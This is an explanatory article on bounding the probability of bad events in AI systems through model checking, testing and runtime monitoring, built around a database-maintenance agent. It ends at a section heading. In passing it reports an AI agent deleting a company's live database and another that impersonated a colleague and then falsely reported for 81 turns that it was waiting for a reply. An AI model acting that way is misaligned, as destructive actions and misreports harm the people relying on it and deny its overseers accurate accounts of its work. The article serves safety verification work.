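# Verifying a bound on the probability of a bad event in AI systems: model checking, testing and runtime monitoring

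## What does a bound on the probability of a bad event say?

Probabilistic verification is a branch of computer science that deals with requirements of the form "this bad event may happen, but with probability at most *p*". Such a requirement accepts that the system will sometimes fail and limits how often. The practice is much older than today's AI. Technical standards for safety-critical equipment use safety integrity levels, which specify acceptable probabilities or rates of failure, and *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) describes how engineers have analysed airbags, pacemakers and spacecraft in these terms.

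AI agents are a newer case. An agent here is a language model that works through a task by itself, issuing commands and reading the results. It may act differently when given the same instructions twice, because the model draws its words at random. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that safety requirements for such agents should also be probabilistic, requiring that the agent violate the policy with probability less than some small ε. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reported that the coding agent Cursor had wiped a company's database. That one event violates the rule "never delete live data", but it doesn't show whether the agent breaks the rule "delete live data in at most one task in a hundred", which allows occasional deletions.

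### The system as a random process

To give an event a probability, we need to describe what can happen and how likely each possibility is. A *state* is a snapshot of the AI system and the relevant parts of its surroundings, such as the contents of a database or the position of a car. A *run* is one complete execution, a sequence of states that may be infinite. At any moment, an observer has seen only a finite first part of the run, called a *prefix*. For each state, a *Markov chain* gives the probability of every possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the system reached it.

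In this example, an agent carries out maintenance tasks on a company's live database, one task per run. It starts in the state "working" and occasionally becomes "exposed", meaning that a risky command is pending. Usually it returns to "working", but sometimes the command runs and deletes live data. The agent is then in the *bad state*, the one the requirement is about. The whole chain, with illustrative numbers, fits in a small table.

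| Present state | Next: working | Next: exposed | Next: finished | Next: bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| working | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0 |
| exposed | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| finished | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| bad | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the rows for "finished" and "bad", the only transition is back to the same state. Kwiatkowska and Parker explain in *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking* that this is the usual convention for states in which a process stops. It makes every run in the model infinite, so no special rule for endings is needed.

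The probability of a prefix is the product of the probabilities of its steps. For example, the prefix "working, working, exposed, bad" has probability 0.89 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.000445. Infinitely many prefixes end in a deletion, some after two steps and some after two hundred. Their probabilities add up to 1/201, which we can calculate by solving a short system of equations instead of listing every prefix. The risk per task is therefore about 0.5%, so the agent passes if the company tolerates 1%.

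Real agents may not satisfy the Markov assumption that the probability of future events depends only on the present state. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run as an alternating sequence of states, actions and observations, and explicitly allows for runs that are not Markov. One agent in the study worked in a simulated software company and had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Halfway through, the description "waiting for an answer" would have fitted both this agent and one that had asked the right person, even though their chances of success were quite different.

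We can fix this by adding the missing history to the state, so that "waiting, question went to the wrong person" becomes a state of its own. Any process becomes Markov if its states hold enough of the past, but this can require a huge number of states. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) observes that a language model chooses its next token (a word or piece of a word) using only the text in its context window, so that text can serve as the state. With a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K tokens, this gives on the order of T^K states. For GPT-3, a 2020 model with a short window by current standards, the table of transition probabilities would have roughly 10^9632 non-zero entries and would still leave out the database. That is too large to work with directly, so a practical model of a language-model agent treats enormous numbers of real situations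 as one state, as "working" does in the table above. Such a reduced model is called an *abstraction*, and the accuracy of its probabilities depends on how well it groups those situations.

### Choices and policies

The database table combines what the agent tends to do with how its surroundings respond. A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, separates them. Each state has a set of available actions, and each action has its own probabilities for the next state, but the model assigns no probabilities to the choice of action. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) gives the example of a robot on a small grid. In one cell, the robot can choose to go east or south-east. If it chooses east, it moves east with probability 0.6 and stays where it is with probability 0.4.

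A *policy* is the rule by which the system picks its actions, and in an AI system that rule is often a neural network. In the general definition, a policy may depend on the entire prefix and may choose actions at random; a memoryless policy depends only on the present state. Fixing the policy removes the open choices and turns the MDP into a Markov chain. In an MDP for the database agent, the actions available in "exposed" would include running the pending command and cancelling it. The 0.95 and 0.05 in the table already reflect a particular agent's policy, and another agent on the same database would have different numbers.

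### The requirement as a formula

In words, the requirement is that a run reaches a bad state within k steps with probability at most p. In the logic PCTL, short for probabilistic computation tree logic, it becomes

P≤p[F≤k bad].

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. "Bad" is a label that the modeller has attached to certain states, or to just one state in the database example. F means "eventually", so F bad is true of a run if the run is in a state with that label at some point. F≤k bad is true only if this happens within the first k steps, where k is called the *horizon*. The expression inside the square brackets is therefore true or false of a single run. P is the total probability of all runs from the initial state for which it is true, and ≤p requires this total to be at most p, the *bound*.

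With p = 0.01 and no deadline, the company's requirement is P≤0.01[F bad], and the database agent satisfies it because 1/201 is less than 0.01. Some papers use the equivalent formula P≥0.99[G ¬bad], where G means "always" and ¬ means "not". It means that, with probability at least 99%, the run never reaches a bad state.

Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson introduced PCTL for Markov chains in a 1994 paper. PCTL extends CTL, a logic that can express that something happens on every run or on some run, but not how probable it is or how soon it happens. The paper's opening example was the requirement that a service follow a request within two seconds with a probability of at least 98%. A year later, Andrea Bianco and Luca de Alfaro extended PCTL to MDPs.

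The complete formula is true or false of a model. *Probably Safe or Live* (Katoen, Song and Zhang, 2014) unfolds a Markov chain into a tree, with the initial state at the root and a branch for each possible next step, labelled with its probability. The paper treats a PCTL requirement as a condition on the whole tree. A run is one path through the tree, along which the agent either deletes data or doesn't, so the 0.5% figure is not a property of any single run.

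On an MDP, the formula has to hold under every policy. A robot satisfies P≥0.8[F≤10 goal] only if every policy, including ones no sensible designer would choose, reaches the goal within ten steps with probability at least 0.8. A safety bound of this kind covers any agent later put in control, but it is often false. To verify a bound for a particular neural network, an engineer fixes that network as the policy and checks the resulting chain. The result applies only to that network in that environment, and no longer applies once the network is retrained.

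### With and without a deadline

For the database agent, the probability of a deletion depends on the horizon. Within one step a deletion is impossible, because the agent has to become exposed first. Within two steps the probability is 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.05%. Within ten steps, about the length of an average task, it is 0.30%. As the horizon grows further, the probability approaches 1/201, or about 0.50%, but never exceeds it.

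The probability stays that low because tasks end. If the state "finished" led back to "working", as it would for an agent that starts the next task as soon as it completes the last, every round would carry a small chance of deletion. With no limit on the number of rounds, the probability of eventually reaching the bad state would be 1, so no bound below 1 could hold. The same is true of any system with finitely many states that runs forever and can always still reach the bad state. A useful requirement for a controller meant to stay on for years therefore needs either a finite horizon or a different quantity, such as a failure rate or a mean time to failure, both of which engineers commonly use for hardware.

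### Per step, per run, per deployment

A risk of "1%" can mean 1% per step, per run or over a whole period of use, and these are very different risks. An agent that gets each step right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, has less than an even chance of getting through 69 steps without a mistake. This calculation assumes the same risk at every step, which isn't true of the database agent. Its risk of deleting data in the next step is zero while it is working and 5% while it is exposed, so the average over a task, about 0.05% per step, isn't the risk at any actual step.

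It is disputed whether the constant-risk rule describes real agents. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that it does, at least roughly, if the length of a task is measured by the time a human would need. Doubling the length then squares the probability of success, so an agent with an 80% chance on one task has a 64% chance on a task twice as long. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports that Ord later came to think the risk falls as a task goes on. The same paper points out a flaw in this inference, which is that averaging several tasks that each have their own constant risk produces a combined curve with a falling risk. One can settle the matter with repeated runs of the same task, but not with success rates across different tasks.

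There is also evidence that failures appear long after the mistakes that cause them. Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs, using a language model to annotate them. The original error typically came less than a fifth of the way through the run, and the visible failure came much later. The sample contains only failures, so it can't be used to estimate the risk per step. But it suggests that the danger at step 50 depends heavily on what went wrong at step 10. Converting a risk per run into a risk per step by dividing, or back again by multiplying, ignores this dependence.

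A small risk per task can become a large risk over a whole deployment. The database agent has a 1 in 201 chance of deleting live data on each task, which is well within its requirement of at most 1%. But if it carries out 1,000 independent tasks, the probability that it never deletes live data is (200/201)^1000, or 0.7%. At least one deletion is 99.3% likely, and the average number is about five. A company that wants at most a 1% chance of any deletion in 1,000 tasks must require a risk per task of about 1 in 100,000, some 500 times lower than this agent's.

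The 99.3% figure assumes that deletions in different tasks are independent. If one flawed instruction affects many tasks at once, the deletions come in clusters. The average stays at five, but a day with no deletions becomes more likely, and the days that do have deletions have more of them on average. The figure of 1 in 100,000 doesn't require independence, because the chance of at least one deletion can't exceed the sum of the risks of the individual tasks.

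The same calculation applies to language models, but at a much larger scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, warn that a model can behave safely throughout a small beta test and still give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, consider a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, and arrive at one harmful answer a day, which is an average. The probability of at least one on a given day is 63%, so a requirement should specify whether it limits the average or this probability.

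A statement of the bound should also specify where a run begins. The database agent always starts in "working", so its risk per task is a single number. A language model starts from whatever the user types, and Angell and colleagues found that even innocuous rewording of a query could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A bound "per query" can mean that the probability is below p for every query, or that its average over some mix of queries is below p. The average can be low even if a few queries are very dangerous, and it can change when users send a different mix of queries.

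### Why not demand zero?

Ideally, p would be zero. In a finite model, as Kwiatkowska and Parker explain, a program can check this bound by looking only at which steps are possible, ignoring their probabilities. In the database example, "working" can lead to "exposed" and "exposed" can lead to "bad". This violates a bound of zero, and would even if the 0.01 were one in a billion. Meeting the bound requires making one of these steps impossible, for instance by giving the agent an account without permission to delete anything. Where the job allows this, it is better than any nonzero bound. But maintenance work sometimes includes deleting things, and then the step has to stay.

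Almost any step is possible for a language model. The final layer of the network gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero, so, as Zekri and colleagues show, the model can get from any full window of text to any other within K tokens, including one that contains a destructive command. Developers can make some texts impossible by cutting off very improbable tokens or always taking the most probable one, but this doesn't guarantee that the harmful texts are among them.

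This argument alone proves little, since a probability of 10^-50 is above zero but too small to matter. Measurements are stronger evidence. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models, without using any tricks to get around the training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most probable answer, that answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. A second model judged the answers, and its errors matter when there are so many of them to judge. A judge that wrongly flagged, on average, one in 10,000 harmless answers would flag 63% of the requests even if every answer were harmless. Olmo's much lower figure under the same judge makes it unlikely, but not impossible, that false alarms explain most of the rise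 for Llama. Overall, the results are consistent with risks that are small but real. The bound therefore has to be a positive number that somebody is prepared to defend, though it can be a strict one. Kwiatkowska and Parker give the example of a security protocol with a chance of intrusion of at most 0.0001%.

### What there is to go on

The way to check such a bound depends on whether one has a model, many runs or a single run in progress. In model checking, a program computes the probability from a model, which may be a table like the one above or something much larger, either exactly or to a known precision. This requires no runs of the real system, and the result is about the model. Testing requires many runs but not a model. One counts how many runs reached the bad state and uses statistics to infer what the true probability could be. In runtime monitoring, a program called the *monitor*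 follows the prefix of the current run and gives a verdict as the prefix grows. *ProbGuard* (2025), a monitor for language-model agents, uses a Markov chain learned from earlier runs to estimate how likely the current run is to remain safe, and raises an alert when that probability falls below a threshold. Its estimate is about how this one run will continue, whereas P≤0.01[F bad] is about all the runs that could have started.

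## How does a model checker compute the probability?

The table for the database agent contains everything a model checker needs. The risk in one state depends only on the risks in the states that can come next, so the model checker computes the risks for all states at once.

### With a deadline

For a requirement with a finite horizon, the model checker starts with no steps left, where the risk is 1 in the bad state and 0 everywhere else. With one step left, the risk in a state is the average of those values over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. "Exposed" leads to "bad" with probability 0.05, so its risk is 0.05. "Working" can't reach "bad" in one step, so its risk is still 0. Averaging the new values in the same way gives the risks with two steps left, then three, and so on up to the horizon. Each round of averaging is called a *backward step*.

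| Steps left | Risk in "working" | Risk in "exposed" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.0005 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.000945 | 0.0505 |
| 4 | 0.00135 | 0.0509 |

For example, a working agent with three steps left can keep working (probability 0.89), become exposed (probability 0.01) or finish the task. With two steps left, the risk is 0.0005 for a working agent, 0.05 for an exposed agent and zero for one that has finished. The risk with three steps left is therefore 0.89 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.000945.

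A backward step uses each possible transition once, so the work is proportional to the horizon times the number of transitions.

### Without a deadline

If there is no limit on the number of steps, the risk in a state has to equal the average of the risks in the next states. Writing x for the risk in "working" and y for the risk in "exposed", we get two equations:

x = 0.89x + 0.01y

y = 0.95x + 0.05

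The first equation gives y = 11x. Substituting this into the second gives 10.05x = 0.05, so x = 1/201 and y = 11/201, or about 5.5%. The risk in "exposed" is slightly above 5% because an agent that gets away with one risky command may issue another later in the task.

The state "finished" doesn't appear in these equations because its risk is already set to 0. Otherwise, its equation would only set its risk equal to itself, which is true of any number. Choosing 1 would give a second solution, in which every state has risk 1. The true risks are the smallest solution. Model checkers therefore first search the graph of possible steps for states that can never reach "bad" and give those states risk 0. A Markov chain's equations then have only one solution.

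Removing states one by one gives the same answer. If we remove "exposed" and connect "working" directly to the states that came after "exposed", a working agent stays in "working" with probability 0.8995, finishes with probability 0.1 and deletes data with probability 0.0005. Of the 0.1005 that leaves "working", 0.0005 goes to "bad", which is 1/201 again. Hartmanns and Modderman (2026), in *Path Abstraction for Markov Reward Models*, study a general form of this shortcut and use it to explain violations. If the bound were 0.1%, the database agent would violate it, and three prefixes would be enough to prove this. In these prefixes, the agent becomes exposed after zero, one or two further steps of work and then immediately deletes data. Their probabilities add up to 0.13%. In a large model, such a set of prefixes can be too big to read, and removing states in stages helps to find a smaller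 set. Hartmanns and Modderman proved that the removals leave the probability unchanged, using the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. The algorithm does not yet have an efficient executable version.

### When the agent has a choice

The model becomes a small MDP if the agent has two options in "exposed". It can run the pending command as before, or it can ask for a review, which lowers the chance of a deletion from 0.05 to 0.01. An agent that never asks for a review still has a risk of 1/201 per task. For an agent that always asks, the second equation becomes y = 0.99x + 0.01, and the risk falls to 1/1001, or about 0.1%.

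Under every policy, the probability of the bad event is between 1/1001 and 1/201, even if the policy's choices depend on the whole prefix or are random. Running the command is riskier than asking whenever 0.95x + 0.05 > 0.99x + 0.01, which holds for every x below 1.

In larger models, the extremes are less obvious and there are too many policies to try one by one. A model with a hundred states and two actions in each has 2^100 memoryless policies. Instead, during the backward step, the program computes the average for each action separately and keeps the largest for the worst case or the smallest for the best case. The results are usually called Pmax and Pmin.

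*Policy iteration* finds the answer by improving a whole policy at a time. Suppose the program is computing the maximum and starts with the policy that always asks. Under that policy, the risk in "exposed" is 1.1%. Running the command once would raise it to 5.1%, so the program switches to that action, solves the equations again and obtains 1/201 for "working". The program then stops because no further switch raises the risk.

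Verifying a bound requires the worst case when the policy is not yet known or when someone else makes the choices in the model. For example, the company may retrain the agent next month, or the choices may be an attacker's. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a security analysis in which the optimal policy was an attack, a sequence of interface calls designed to discover a customer's PIN. But the worst case can be too strict for a particular agent. With a bound of 0.2%, the MDP does not satisfy the formula P≤0.002[F bad], although an agent that always asks for a review would.

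A designer can use Pmin to check whether any policy could meet the bound. If the company needs a risk per task of at most 1 in 100,000, even an agent that always asks for a review is about a hundred times too risky. More training can't reduce the risk below Pmin, so the company would have to change the environment, for instance by withdrawing permissions.

Some methods for controlling AI agents also use the minimum probability. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) computes the risk of every action in every state over a fixed number of steps, assuming that the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. If the agent then behaves less safely, its risk is higher than the computed value.

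Both extremes are also calculated over policies that can see the whole state, which real agents often can't. Limited sight rules out some policies, so Pmax is still a valid upper bound, but Pmin may be unattainable. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) gives an example based on Orchard, a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. In the modified version, somebody steals some of the fruit before the game starts. Players who can see the trees then win with probability 66.6% if they play perfectly, and players who can't see them win with probability 66.0%. The second number took significantly longer to compute. For models with hidden states and no deadline, no algorithm can always decide whether a bound holds.

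### Requirements about order and timing

Many requirements depend on the history of a run, so they can't be written as labels on single states. For example, an agent may have to back up a table before changing it, or answer a request within five steps. In the database example, suppose the company tolerates one risky command per task but counts a second as a violation. Whether the state "exposed" is a violation then depends on how many risky commands the agent has run during the task.

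A small automaton can record the missing history. It has three states, for zero, one, and two or more risky commands so far, and moves up by one each time the agent enters "exposed". The model checker runs the automaton alongside the Markov chain and treats each pair of states as a single state, such as "working, one so far". The combined model, or *product*, has at most 4 × 3 = 12 states, and only seven of them can occur if we stop at the second risky command. The risk is now the probability of reaching "exposed, two so far", which the model checker computes with the same equations. A working agent becomes exposed before finishing with probability 0.01/0.11, or 1/11. It then returns to work with probability 0.95 and becomes exposed again with probability 1/11. The risk is therefore 1/11 × 0.95 × 1/11, or about 0.8% per task.

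Other requirements need different automata. The automaton for the backup rule records whether a backup exists, and the one for the five-step limit counts the steps since the request, which takes a few extra states.

Some requirements concern an entire endless run, such as that a robot must return to its charging station again and again. Engineers write these in linear temporal logic, or LTL, which allows "eventually" and "always" to be nested. No finite prefix of the run settles such a requirement, so the program cannot check it by looking for a single state to reach. Instead, it searches the product for *end components*, which are groups of states where some policy can keep the run forever. It selects those in which the run can satisfy the requirement and computes the probability of reaching one of them. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that the running time of the full method is polynomial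 in the size of the MDP but doubly exponential in the length of the formula, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. The method is still practical for short formulas. A plain reachability requirement needs no automaton, and the running time is only linear in the length of the formula.

### Why the computed risk can be too low

A large model can have millions of equations, and most tools don't solve them directly. They use *value iteration*, which starts from 0 and repeats the backward step until the values barely change. After k rounds, the values are the risks within k steps, as in the table above. They approach the true risk from below and, apart from rounding, never exceed it. Stopping early can therefore underestimate the risk and make a system appear to meet a bound that it violates.

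The program usually stops once no value has changed by more than a small amount ε in the last round. With ε = 0.001, it would stop after two rounds on the database agent, because in the second round the risk in "working" rises by only 0.0005 and the risk in "exposed" doesn't change. It would report a risk of 0.0005, but the true risk is ten times higher. If the bound were 0.1%, the agent would wrongly pass.

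Choosing a smaller ε helps with this agent, but not with every agent. An agent on standby might, at each step, delete data with probability one in ten million, shut down with the same probability, and otherwise keep waiting. Deletion and shutdown are equally likely, so the risk of deletion is 1/2. Value iteration with ε = 10^-6 computes 0.0000001 in its first round and stops there because the change is smaller than ε. If the stopping rule used the relative change instead, the program would run for about 900,000 rounds and then report 0.083, still far too low. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, note that the result can be arbitrarily wrong under either rule. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) reports that the problem also affects practical benchmarks.

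A loose tolerance can cause a noticeable error. For Orchard, the model checker Storm computes a best winning probability of 0.63 with its default precision of 10^-6. When Volk and colleagues loosened the precision to 0.1, Storm returned 0.58. That error is within the tolerance they set, but if the event had been a crash, Storm would have underestimated its probability by five percentage points.

### Closing in from both sides

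*Interval iteration* fixes the stopping rule by adding a second sequence of values, which starts at 1 and decreases. The true risk always lies between the two sequences, so the error can be no larger than the gap between them. After ten rounds, the database agent's risk is known to lie between 0.3% and 35%. After 50 rounds, the range is 0.49% to 1.03%. One more round lowers the upper value to 0.97%. This proves the company's bound of 1%, so the program can stop without finding the exact risk. Narrowing the gap to 10^-6 takes about 130 rounds.

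The upper sequence can get stuck at 1 if a policy can circle forever within a group of states. This is the same problem as with "finished", and the remedy is similar. Before iterating, the program finds these groups, called end components, and simplifies the model, for instance by merging each group into one state. *Sound Value Iteration* gets an upper bound differently. It computes both the risk within k steps and the probability that the run could still reach the bad state after k steps. The true risk can't exceed the sum of the two.

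Interval iteration has a sound stopping rule, but it can still be slow. For the standby agent, it would need almost 70 million rounds to bring its upper and lower bounds within 10^-6 of each other, although the problem is a single equation that can be solved in one line.

### Checking the checker

Even a correct method can give a wrong answer if the program contains a mistake. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, list four sources of error: ordinary bugs, unsound algorithms and shortcuts, rounding, and faults in third-party software that the tool uses. Kohlen and colleagues, for example, found that the published pseudocode for sound value iteration has an omission that shows up on only one of 78 benchmark models. They also report that an existing implementation of interval iteration for expected costs and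 rewards never reaches an answer for some inputs.

One solution is to have the program produce a *certificate*, which anyone can check without trusting the program. For an upper bound, the certificate consists of one number for each state, such that a backward step doesn't increase any of them. In the database example, we can use 0.01 for "working", 0.1 for "exposed", 0 for "finished" and 1 for "bad". A backward step changes 0.01 to 0.0099. It changes 0.1 to 0.0595 if the agent runs the command and to 0.0199 if it asks for a review. No number increases under either action, which proves that the risk per task is at most 1% under every policy.

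A short induction shows that the true risks are never higher than the certificate's numbers. This is true with no steps left. Suppose it is true with k steps left. Averaging smaller numbers can't give a larger result, and a backward step doesn't raise the certificate's numbers, so it is also true with k + 1 steps left. The bound therefore holds for every finite horizon, and also when there is no time limit. The proof works even when the certificate's numbers are higher than the true risks. The 0.1 for "exposed", for example, is nearly twice the true risk.

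Every true upper bound on a finite MDP has such a certificate, because the exact risks themselves form one. A certificate for a lower bound, which would prove a violation, must also contain a count for each state showing that the run can make progress towards the bad state. Without these counts, assigning 1 to every state would pass the corresponding test. For a machine with continuous positions and speeds, a certificate has to be a function instead of a list of numbers.

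Chatterjee and colleagues added certificates to Storm and tried them on 447 benchmark problems. Ordinary computer arithmetic often made the certificates invalid, because a rounding error in the last digit can make a number go up when it shouldn't. This became much rarer when the program rounded upper values up and lower values down, and mixed each new value with the old one to slow the iteration slightly. Together, this version and a method using exact fractions solved and certified 396 of the problems. Models with up to 100,000 states usually took less than a minute, while those with more than ten million usually exceeded the 15-minute limit. The team also used Isabelle/HOL to build a certificate checker and prove it correct. During development, the certificates exposed bugs in the new code. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier,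 Chau and colleagues, 2025) has since extended the idea to combinations of requirements, including those about endless runs.

Kohlen and colleagues verified the solver itself by proving interval iteration correct in Isabelle/HOL and deriving low-level code, including its rounding, from the proof. They put the code into mcsta, another model checker, and ran it on 49 problems with one million to 100 million states. It was about as fast as the unverified versions. The proof guarantees that the true risk lies between the two reported values. The rounded values came close together on every problem tested, but the proof doesn't guarantee that they always will.

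A verified solver doesn't need a separate check for each result, but certificates let programmers change the solver without redoing a proof. In both projects, unverified code still reads the engineer's description and builds the MDP, so an error in that code could lead to a correct proof about the wrong model.

### How large can the model be?

Linear programming can find the exact maximum probability in time polynomial in the number of states, in effect by searching for the smallest possible certificate. Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues note in *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* that policy iteration and the common variants of value iteration generally need exponential time in the worst case. In their experiments, however, value iteration was still a sensible default, particularly a variant that guesses an upper bound and then checks it. Other methods did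 better in specific settings.

The main obstacle is *state explosion*: the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. If the model of the database has to record whether each of 20 tables is intact, locked or altered, it needs at least 3^20 states, or about 3.5 billion, and one more table triples that number.

In PRISM, a model checker developed since about 2002 at the universities of Birmingham and Oxford, the engineer describes the variables and the rules for changing them in a short program. The tool then generates the states, so the engineer doesn't have to write them out by hand. Storm, which is about ten years old, also reads PRISM's language. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) describes Storm's other input formats, which include fault trees, and its interchangeable solvers. Engineers can also control Storm from Python.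 Queries to either tool look much like the formulas above. For example, `Pmax=? [F "bad"]` is the query for the highest probability of reaching a bad state under any policy. Storm can also return a policy that attains this maximum, so an engineer can see which choices cause the risk.

Orchard shows how quickly models grow. With two kinds of fruit, two pieces of each and a raven two steps away, the game has 90 states. The full game, with four kinds and four pieces of each, has 22,469. Volk and colleagues show two ways to shrink the model without changing the answer. The first is to merge states that behave identically, which removes 95% of the states. For instance, one apple and three pears give the same chance of winning as three apples and one pear. The second is to store the transitions as a *decision diagram*, a graph that keeps repeated patterns only once. This represents nearly 45,000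 transitions with 946 nodes.

Decision diagrams have made much larger models feasible, provided the models have a regular structure. Kwiatkowska and colleagues cite an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol with models of more than 10^10 states. A communication protocol is regular because its designers gave it a few simple rules. The text in a language model's context window is much less regular, so in practice a certificate for an agent built on a language model is a proof about an abstraction of that agent.

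## How is a bound proved for a neural network that controls a machine?

Some machines work in surroundings that engineers can describe exactly, such as a pendulum that obeys known equations of motion or a game with written rules. If a trained neural network controls such a machine, the network and the surroundings together determine a Markov chain. This chain is hard to write down because the network is a long formula rather than a table of actions, and a machine with continuous positions and speeds has infinitely many states.

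Engineers either reduce the machine to a finite model and give it to a model checker, or look for a certificate.

### Asking the network in every state

If the number of states is finite and not too large, the engineer doesn't need to look inside the network. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) build a Markov chain from the network's outputs. Starting in the initial state, they get the network's probability for each action, follow every action with a probability above zero, and do the same in each new state they reach. In their small example, the network picks "up" with probability 0.3 and "down" with probability 0.7. "Up" leads to one particular state with probability 0.8 and "down" with probability 0.4, so the chain moves to that state with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52. Once the chain is complete, the model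 checker Storm solves its equations.

Gross and Spieker trained their networks by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards by trial and error. In one game, where the agent has to avoid two moving obstacles on a grid, the trained network collided within 100 steps with probability 0.84. The chain had 15,625 states and almost 900,000 transitions, and the calculation took 22 minutes, nearly all of it spent building the chain. Checking the game without the network, under the worst possible policy, took two seconds and gave a collision probability of 1, which is a correct but uninformative upper bound for this network.

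In another game, a climber has to dodge falling objects. When the network drew its actions at random according to its own probabilities, the climber was certain to be hit eventually. There was no deadline, so even rare bad draws could add up to certainty. With the same weights, the probability of being hit was 0 if the network always took the most probable action. A bound for a neural policy therefore has to specify how the network's outputs become actions.

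The method works for networks of any size because the program only has to run them. It requires discrete states and actions, a network that chooses each action from the current state alone, and exact rules for how the surroundings behave. In *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, Dong, Zhao and Huang (2022) had no such rules for their robot, so they counted transitions in sampled runs. This estimates the chain's transition probabilities but does not prove a bound.

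### Grouping states into regions

A pendulum has infinitely many possible states (combinations of angle and speed), so no program can check the network's action in each one. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) introduced a method called MOSAIC that groups the states into boxes. One box might cover angles between 1 and 2 degrees and a small range of speeds. The program then has to prove that the network picks the same action everywhere in the box.

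To do this, the program computes upper and lower bounds on the network's output. Each neuron in these networks outputs its input if the input is positive, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the input x of one neuron ranges from −1 to 3 across the box. The program replaces the neuron with three inequalities for its output y, namely y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ 0.75(x + 1). These include the true output but leave some slack. At x = 0, for example, the true output is 0, but the inequalities allow anything up to 0.75. The slack accumulates from layer to layer, and the final bounds may be too loose to determine which action the network picks. If so, the program halves the box and tries again. In a smaller box where x is always positive, the neuron outputs exactly x and adds no slack.

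For a given action, the equations of motion give a new box that contains every state the machine could be in after one step. The boxes become the states of an MDP. If the network picks different actions in different parts of a box, the MDP allows for the machine being in any of those parts. Pmax is the maximum probability of the bad event over all these possibilities, so it is an upper bound on the risk from every starting point in the box. The bound can be much too high because the boxes also contain states that the machine never reaches.

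Bacci and Parker applied MOSAIC to a pendulum, which has two state variables, and to a pole balanced on a moving cart, which has four. The networks had three layers of 64 neurons. The randomness came from a fault that made an action take effect twice with probability 0.2. The method proved a risk of zero for some of the pendulum's starting states, and splitting the boxes into smaller ones enlarged this safe area. But the horizon was only seven steps, while a training attempt could last 1,000. Even for seven steps, the pendulum analysis took up to 225,000 boxes and about 50 minutes. Gross and Spieker mention two later methods from the same line of work, one for unlimited time and one for networks that choose at random, but report that these methods scale poorly to networks with many layers and neurons.

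Grouping also helps with discrete problems that have too many states to list. In *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2025), the program begins with only two groups, bad states and all others, and computes the worst case. This first result is usually far too high. The program then takes the most probable routes to a bad state in the grouped model and uses a constraint solver to check whether the network could really follow them. If it couldn't, the program splits a group to remove the false alarm and recomputes the worst case. It stops when the worst case is below the bound or when it finds real runs that violate the bound.

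One test problem was to stack blocks that sometimes fall onto the table, where too many fallen blocks count as a failure. Another was to drive a truck that sometimes loses a package. Each network had two hidden layers. The table shows some of the results.

| Task | Neurons per hidden layer | Proven range for the risk | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 16 | 0.37 to 0.41 | 18 seconds |
| 4 blocks | 32 | 0.25 to 0.27 | 33 seconds |
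| 4 blocks | 64 | 0.17 to 0.19 | 2.1 hours |
| 6 blocks | 32 | 0.27 to 0.30 | 4.0 hours |
| 8 blocks | 32 | 0.95 to 1 | 8.7 hours |
| Truck | 32 | 0.10 to 1 | hit the limit |

The program finished 16 of 32 problems within 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory. In ten of those 16, it proved that the policy fails at least 95% of the time. The lowest upper bound it proved for any network was 19%, far above the 1% that the database company wanted. This is partly because several of the policies were bad.

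Earlier tools did far worse on the same problems. Vinzent and colleagues tried five established model checkers, including PRISM and Storm, and only one configuration of Storm solved any problem. It solved one, in 180 seconds, while the new program took less than 80 seconds on the same problem. None of these tools accepts a neural network as input, so the team had to translate every neuron into variables of the model, which put the tools at a heavy disadvantage. The comparison leaves out Gross and Spieker's approach, which runs the network outside the model, but listing all the states was infeasible on these problems.

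### Replacing a camera with a table of its errors

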